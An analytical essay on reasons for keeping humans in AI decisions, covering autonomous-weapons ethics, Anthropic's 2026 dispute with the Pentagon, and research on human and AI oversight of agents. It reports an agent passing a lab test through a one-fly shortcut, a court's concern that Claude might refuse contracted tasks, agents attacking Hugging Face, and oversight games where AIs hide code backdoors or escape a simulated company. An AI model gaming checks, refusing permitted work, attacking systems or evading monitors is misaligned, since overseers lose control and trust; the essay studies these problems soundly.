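The argument from respect, or dignity, has three premises. Killing, imprisoning or evicting people does them grave harm. Anyone who does such harm owes the person some recognition that her life matters, which includes considering whether the harm is justified in her case. A machine can process every fact about her without recognising that her life matters. If all three are true, a human has to make the decision, however accurate the machine is.

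The third premise is the most vulnerable to progress in AI. Someone who thinks future machines could understand what a life is worth might expect this reason to lapse too. It holds regardless of what machines can do only for people who think that no machine could have that understanding, or that recognition of a life's worth must come from another human.

Critics object that refusing to use a more accurate machine leads to more deaths. Suppose officers wrongly kill civilians in 3% of the attacks they approve, and a machine deciding alone would do so in 2%. Over 1,000 attacks, requiring human decisions would mean ten more attacks that wrongly kill civilians, and the victims' families may not care that an officer deliberated first.

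Defenders can reply that most people already refuse to count lives this way. A surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others, even though more would survive. But the reply gets weaker as the machine's advantage over people grows, and few people would stick to it if the machine hardly ever made a mistake.

A more practical answer is that the choice can often be avoided. An army could let the machine block attacks but never start one. If it blocked half of the officers' wrongful attacks, the rate would fall to 1.5%, below the machine's own rate, and a person would still decide on every attack. The machine would also block some lawful attacks, which is a real drawback in a war. Similarly, the benefits office could let the software grant claims by itself but require a caseworker to decide every refusal.

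In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. If a weapon really chooses for itself, its programmers could not have predicted the choice and may have warned the buyer that they couldn't. The commander did not control the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

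One objection is that the law can assign responsibility. Employers pay for damage that their staff cause, even when the employers did nothing wrong. The Pentagon takes a similar position on AI. An official told NOTUS that responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Sparrow's supporters can answer that such a rule ensures someone can be blamed, but is fair only if that person could have foreseen and prevented the harm.

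That answer makes the accountability argument depend partly on capability, because a commander knows better what he is answering for when the weapon he releases is more predictable. The argument also does not require anyone to approve each attack. A commander who decides where a weapon may operate, and for how long, could fairly answer for the results if tests had shown him how it behaves there.

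### Legitimacy and concentrated power

In a democracy, officials who use force or withhold money act on authority that voters gave them and can take back. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher worried that this arrangement fails when decisions come from systems that citizens cannot follow. His argument depends on the premise that public power needs a justification that the people subject to it can understand and challenge. If nobody can explain why the software reached a decision, citizens have lost that justification, even if the decision is good.

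The usual objection is that parliaments already delegate work to bodies such as central banks, whose models few voters understand. Software that applies a statute identically everywhere might even produce decisions closer to what voters wanted than hundreds of caseworkers with different habits would. However, central bankers give reasons in public, answer to elected politicians and hold powers that parliament can withdraw. To be legitimate in the same way, a benefits system needs people who can explain its rules, hear appeals and change the software, but it does not obviously need a caseworker on every claim.

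Some argue that keeping people in certain roles guards against concentrated power. Rulers who want to turn the state's force on their own citizens have needed many people to carry out the order, and some of those people refuse. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Obedient machines would remove that obstacle. Unlike the other reasons for keeping roles human, this one gets stronger as machines improve, because rulers then need fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about workers and taxpayers. Senator Ruben Gallego made a related argument about foreign wars, telling NOTUS that letting AI take people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war.

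But soldiers have a poor record of restraining their rulers, and most atrocities have had enough willing participants. Designers might build machines that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do. However, whoever controls the software could delete the refusals from every machine in one update, while coup plotters have to win over a human army unit by unit. If the company that wrote the refusals kept control of them, it would have power over the army, and the Pentagon made roughly this complaint about Anthropic in 2026.

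### Arkin and Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the case for armed robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It also has no fear or anger, and need not share the human tendency to explain away evidence that contradicts expectations. Arkin compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave, citing a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. He proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each intended attack against coded rules of war and blocks any that break them.

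Arkin did not claim that robots could already meet this standard. He later supported a moratorium on their use until they could, rather than a ban. In his view, the human role in killing depends entirely on what robots can do, and once they spare more civilians than human soldiers do, armies have a moral reason to use them.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, has used both kinds of reason. Much of *Losing Humanity* (2012), which it wrote with a Harvard law clinic, concerns what robots could not do, such as tell a fighter from a frightened civilian. Arkin can reply that robots cannot do these things yet. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), the two organisations added that a machine cannot grasp the value of a life or the significance of its loss, and that delegating the decision to kill therefore violates the victim's dignity. Better target recognition would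 not answer that objection. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds.

Critics of the dignity argument point out that a gunner who shells a map reference knows nothing about the people there either. Its supporters can reply that the gunner, or an officer above him, has at least judged that these people are a lawful target at this moment. Most countries have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, the older weapons that come closest to picking their own victims, but this supports the argument only weakly, because the ban was motivated more by the maiming of civilians than by any principle about who decides.

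The dignity argument is strongest against autonomous weapons that target individual people. It has little force against an autonomous gun on a ship that shoots down incoming missiles. A designer who accepts the argument could therefore still automate missile defence, where a human approver would often be too slow to help.

### Anthropic's refusal and the court cases

Liang (2026) recounts in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered suppliers to let the Pentagon put their AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude was already widely used on classified networks, would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop.

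On 26 February, Amodei (2026) explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons need guardrails that do not exist yet. He acknowledged, however, that they "may prove critical" to national defence. Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

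These reasons depend on how capable AI is, but Amodei's reason for the surveillance limit would hold even if models improved. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and noted that powerful AI can assemble scattered, harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life. Better models would make that problem worse.

On weapons, Anthropic's position was much closer to Arkin's than to Human Rights Watch's. But its statement gave no measure of "reliable enough", so the Pentagon could not tell from it what result would end the restriction or who would judge that result.

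The Pentagon said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they agreed about current practice but disagreed about who may decide to change it. The Pentagon's own policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve it. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, the Pentagon could therefore move towards fuller autonomy without asking its supplier. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

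In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually applied to foreign adversaries. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, military contractors must now certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in defence work. The government relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, and the courts have disagreed:

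- In California, a federal court first stopped the administration from enforcing a wider ban on Claude. In August the judge ruled for Anthropic on the designation itself, which Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that the judge called "unlawful retaliation".
- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused to suspend the parallel designation and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant.

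Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

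The judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, so they did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. For designers, the Washington ruling shows that a human role is fragile when it exists only because a supplier insists on it, since the customer may treat the restriction as a defect and buy from someone else. Before that ruling, President Trump had already made this general policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), his June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

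### The targeting doctrine and the weapons directive

In April, while the lawsuits went on, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reported on the document in June, in an article carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so people who now approve actions would supervise them instead. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

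Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter, because the official described the present and the chapter concerns the future. But the promise of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, and the Pentagon can decide which decisions are critical.

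The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, which NDTV says it does not supply. It argues for autonomy mainly on grounds of speed. Anyone who defends human decisions on grounds of dignity has to accept that an army that waits for an officer to decide may sometimes lose to one that doesn't.

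The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the rules that bind weapon designers. One of its stated purposes is to make failures less likely and less harmful, an aim that depends on what the machines can do. Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordering a review every year after that.

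Reactions to the order again mixed the two kinds of reason. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons, and warned that adversaries might trigger accidents in systems fielded too quickly. Those worries concern reliability, but his remark to NOTUS about easier wars does not. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, separated the two kinds of reason. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to care about reliability, and that it would be useful for Congress to codify the human role in decisions to use force.

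Others want to change what the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, complains that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The definition affects who counts as an overseer. If only the drone is the weapon, an officer who launches it seems to be in control, even if software chose the target and the officer merely agreed.

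The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December no news report had described an updated directive on human judgment, although the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to spread these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

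Congress may settle some of those rules itself. In June a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that, as Liang describes it, would require that operators receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to record how it selected targets. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and because that ban contains no performance test, it would still apply to more capable systems. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

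### What each kind of reason requires of a design

If a human role exists because machines are not yet reliable enough, its designers should write down what measured result would end or reduce the role, which cases count, and who judges them. For example, Anthropic could have offered to lift its restriction once a model misidentified targets less often than trained troops did, in trials where an opponent jammed the sensors and tried to deceive the model. The test should start over whenever the model is replaced.

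Without such a test, a temporary reason can keep people in a role long after it has stopped being true. The opposite mistake is to defend a role on grounds of reliability, which are easier to argue, when the real concern is dignity. Campaigners who do this will have no argument left once the machine proves reliable.

A role that rests on dignity or accountability requires a person with real authority and information, but not proof that the person is more accurate than the machine. In the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. According to NOTUS, reportedly outdated data had labelled the school a military facility. NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Whatever part AI played, an approver who saw only that label could not have considered the children, and blaming her afterwards would have been unfair. She would have needed recent images, time to look at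 them and the power to refuse. Some targeting experts suggest that software could help, for example by checking targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

Time is the hardest of these to provide. NOTUS reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war. Working around the clock, one person approving them all would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten people sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. An army that keeps approvers for the sake of dignity therefore has to employ enough of them or attack more slowly. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

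Each reason supports a somewhat different role:

| Reason for a human role | Does a better machine weaken it? | Role it supports | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes, until the trigger ends it | Approver, supervisor or fallback operator | Enough skill to improve the result |
| Respect for the person | No, unless machines could recognise a person's worth | Approver of harmful decisions | Time, the facts of the case and the power to refuse |
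| Accountability | Partly, if the machine becomes more predictable | Commander or manager who sets limits | Knowledge of how the system behaves, and records |
| Democratic legitimacy | Not if its reasons remain obscure | Officials who set rules and hear appeals | Reasons they can give in public, and power to change the system |
| Limits on concentrated power | No, it becomes stronger | Many people whose refusal would stop the operation | Protection when they refuse |

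Keeping a role human on principle can still have a cost. With the better version of the benefits software, having a caseworker review a claim costs 0.90 units more than it saves, or 18,000 units a year over 20,000 claims. If the office decides that it owes a human decision only to people it refuses, and they make up a fifth of claimants, the net cost falls to about 3,600 units, assuming that reviewing a refusal has the same net cost as reviewing any other claim. The office can then ask its managers, or voters, whether they accept that cost.

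An office that has both kinds of reason should record them separately. The benefits office might have caseworkers approve every decision until an audit shows the software's error rate is below break-even, and only refusals after that. If the office had recorded only its doubts about the software's accuracy, it would probably let all the approvers go once the software passed the audit.

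## Whether people can check capable machines

The benefits office may have a caseworker review every refusal because the software is unproven, or because it believes claimants deserve a human decision. Either way, she does little good if she cannot tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one. Much of the disagreement about oversight is about whether people will still be able to recognize machines' mistakes as the machines improve. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, given good tools. Those who plan for rapid progress expect people to fail in some of the cases that matter most.

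### Four things an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* She can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
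- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on an action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. Someone exhausted, or numbed by hours of watching nothing happen, may lack it.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest or lack of motivation gets in the way.

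Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the result. A caseworker who could not have known that a refusal was wrong is therefore not an effective overseer and cannot fairly be blamed for it.

More capable machines affect some of the four conditions more than others. Causal power depends mostly on how designers build the system. A "refuse" button works as well on a capable model as on a weak one, although a faster system may leave too little time to press it. Greater capability threatens epistemic access more, because a more capable machine can produce longer work, faster, in fields the overseer knows less well.

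A machine's reliability indirectly weakens its overseers' self-control and good intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, is especially likely with a system that works well. It is then rational for overseers to attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can become a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". Their argument is conceptual, so it does not show how large these effects are.

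### Ironies of Automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial plant operators, described the same difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with the ones they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Monitoring automation and taking over from it both get harder as the automation improves. People monitor poorly when almost nothing happens. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she may have no way of telling whether a particular decision is good. When she has to take over, she is out of practice and has not been following the process closely enough to know its current state. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated plants need more training, not less, to prepare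 them for rare but crucial interventions.

Suppose a caseworker reviews software's decisions on 100 claims a day. If the software errs on 5% of them, she encounters five errors a day and soon learns what they look like. At 0.5%, she encounters one every two days. At 0.01%, she encounters one every 100 working days, or about five months, and if she misses it, she may not see another for five months.

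A system can become safer overall as its automation improves, despite the irony Bainbridge describes. Airliners have become much safer since 1983 while their automation has grown. An excellent machine with a poor overseer may still be safer than a bad machine with an alert one. Bainbridge's argument matters most where the few remaining failures are severe and the designer is counting on a person to catch them.

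### Wrong suggestions and lost skill

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans on a standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but they still followed many of the wrong suggestions, and their accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

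When automation performs steadily, its faults are harder to notice. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people carry out several simulated flying tasks while automation monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the engines missed very few. The problem in this experiment was therefore divided attention rather than an inability to recognise failures, which suggests that an office could reduce it.

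Loss of skill would be harder to repair. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for it in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

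Critics have objected that something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, below their earlier unaided rate. That difference could be due to chance, but AI usually raises detection, so the figure is some evidence that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

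Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. She may have kept the skill but fallen into the habit of waiting for the machine to point things out. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a reminder might fix a habit, while a lost skill takes retraining. The study is a reason to measure overseers' unaided performance regularly, but it is not yet good evidence of how fast skill declines.

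### What people approve when agents ask

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent wants to finish a job and is also supposed to check the agent doing it. Plans, messages and actions arrive faster than she can read them, interrupted by requests for permission. After enough requests, she stops reading them closely. Over time, she does less of the work herself and loses the knowledge she needs to judge it.

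Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those make careless approval more likely. This loop is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and includes no experiment showing it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts on the user's authority, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

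Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggest that users change how they oversee it as they gain experience. New users let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News, reporting on the same Anthropic study, puts the share above 40% among people who have used it for about 750 sessions. Those users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving the agent's actions to supervising its work. That may be a sensible adaptation, but the interruption rate does not measure how many faults users missed.

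Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later provided more direct evidence, reporting that users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone proves little, because most requests are for harmless actions. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are clearly willing to refuse. However, someone may reject a plan as a matter of taste, without finding an error in it.

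The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was dangerous, so approving the request did no harm. Testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while an automated check, itself an AI system, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

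In Anthropic's counts, the automated check missed 116 commands, and people caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired human approver placed behind a good automated check may therefore add almost nothing.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to defend making the automated check the default in place of manual approval. It does not report how often the check wrongly blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so readers cannot work out the check's net value. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

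People did much better in another experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who approved each action individually let through 96 of the 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond what the agent should have done. They stopped about 60%, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The kinds of action differed, which could explain part of the gap. But each of these participants also saw seven bad actions in a short session, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one among many harmless requests. Bainbridge's argument would predict this pattern, and it means that a catch rate from a short test full of faults will overstate how well an approver does in ordinary use.

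Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't always check its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review alone can miss harmful actions because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the finished code.

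Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more careless approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show what caused these differences. Still, an office should not expect a warning email to make its approvers more careful.

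Developers who looked at a display of the agent's exact changes were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. Again, the survey cannot show causation, but the result fits what practitioners told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. These practitioners understood an agent mainly through what they could observe and review, and were much less sure what it did out of view. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

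### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

An auditor can wait until an agent has finished before working out what it did, but this can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh give an example in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. Researchers asked a team of five cooperating agents which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and their log was 7,230 words long, which takes about half an hour to read.

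A serious incident can leave far more to read. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the July incident in which about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One person spending 30 seconds on each item would need nearly 15 working weeks to review them all.

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks properly. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined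 how the agent had reached its answer.

A benefits office could make the same mistake if its auditors checked only whether each payment was roughly right. They might approve software that estimated a claimant's rent from her neighbours' rents, which would be right on most claims but badly wrong for anyone whose rent was unusual.

To monitor the work, the laboratory's lead researcher checked a few signs that mattered to the method. For example, a fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so the lines that trace them on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something has gone wrong. But the graph does not reveal every error. Two programming languages count from different starting numbers, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

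Passi and Singh use "steering" for what a user does before an agent starts, such as restricting its access to files, limiting its spending or dividing the task into smaller steps. An instruction to calculate each fly's average first might have prevented the shortcut, but only someone who had foreseen the shortcut would have thought to write one. Steering therefore depends on expert knowledge, as monitoring does, although the expert can apply it without rushing.

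These observations come from one laboratory, whose staff were testing agents and had time to investigate. They are good evidence of what thorough checking involves, but weak evidence of how often ordinary users would miss the same faults. Few users seem to check their agents' work. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit their agents' actions.

### When checking is easier than doing

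An overseer can check some work without being as skilled as the machine that did it. Solving a crossword can take hours, but confirming that the answers fit takes a few minutes. The payroll company can check that the payments an agent prepared add up to the sum that left the bank, even if nobody there could have written the agent's code. The benefits office can check the software's calculation with a second, simpler program.

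These checks are easy because they do not repeat the work. Without such a test, the checker has to understand what the machine did, which can be as hard as doing the work. About 59% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Omissions are even harder to spot, because a caseworker can verify every figure in a refusal without noticing that the software never considered the claimant's disability.

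AI can help with the harder kind of checking. "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult questions and an unreliable AI assistant to discuss them with. The people did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided. This result is more encouraging than the average for human–AI combinations, but the assistant was not trying to mislead the participants.

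Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a more adversarial setup in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models that had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who had not read it. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Although the judges knew less than either debater, each debater could help its own case by exposing the other's false claims. The method needs two systems that really oppose each other and a dispute that quotations from a text can largely settle. A benefits office could try it on contested refusals, with one model arguing for the claimant, but the 88% accuracy may not carry over.

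### Weaker overseers and stronger machines

If AI helps with the checking, part of the problem is whether a weaker, more trusted AI system can oversee a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how this depends on the gap in capability between the two. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight, and rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent.

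The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating in a game exceeds the overseer's by g points, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an evenly matched AI system, 36% of the time when 100 Elo points behind, 24% when 200 behind, and 9% when 400 behind.

The same gap in general capability can produce different gaps in different games, so Engels and colleagues compared the game ratings with a general rating from a public leaderboard. They estimated how well oversight would work across a general gap of 400 points. They allowed for several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. The estimates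 below use the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy through discussion and votes | 13.5% | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, opponents faster |
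| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Overseers improve, opponents hardly change |

Debate's higher success rate, 51.7%, is almost no better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally falls further as the gap widens.

These figures are better evidence that the gap matters than of how often real oversight would fail. They come from fitting straight lines to the results, which assumes that neither side's skill levels off. The opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to, and one game was pure role-play. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. Among the flaws that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to notice, so the 10% estimate does not show that more capable models hide things better.

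The overseers in these games were also AI models. In three of the four games, greater general capability helped the overseer more than the opponent. The payroll company could take this as a reason to upgrade its AI monitors whenever it upgrades its agents. Its engineers will not improve at the same rate, so the monitors will catch a growing share of the faults. The engineers would still have to decide whether to trust each new monitor, and they could test it on faults they already know about. This takes much less skill than finding an unknown fault, but it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include.

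## What capability forecasts can tell a designer

How quickly the payroll company's engineers will fall behind their agents depends on how fast the agents improve, so the company has a practical reason to read forecasts. Most forecasts concern test tasks, or milestones such as the automation of AI research, and few mention oversight. A designer has to turn them into a statement about a job in her own organisation, with a task, a level of reliability and a date. An example is "by late 2027, agents may install routine updates so reliably that approving each one costs more than it saves".

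### What a time horizon measures

Many forecasts start from the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR describes how it estimates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

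A model's 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. The model may work unattended for less time than that, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results, so the horizon does not apply to every 12-hour job. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knew the system well might need far less time.

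METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest results, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

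Estimates of a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, are least certain for the longest horizons. To estimate a horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The tasks in its first benchmark took people at most 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and in May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks helps, but timing people on them is expensive, and METR estimates how long tasks take where it has no reliable human times.

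*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's re-analysis, found that if METR's human completion times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The available data could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time too.

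Doubling an AI system's time horizon is a bigger improvement at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, and a trend line drawn through both periods combines easy doublings with hard ones.

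### How far apart forecasts move in two years

Suppose the payroll company signs a two-year contract for agents that now have a horizon of one working week. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/D) by the end of the contract.

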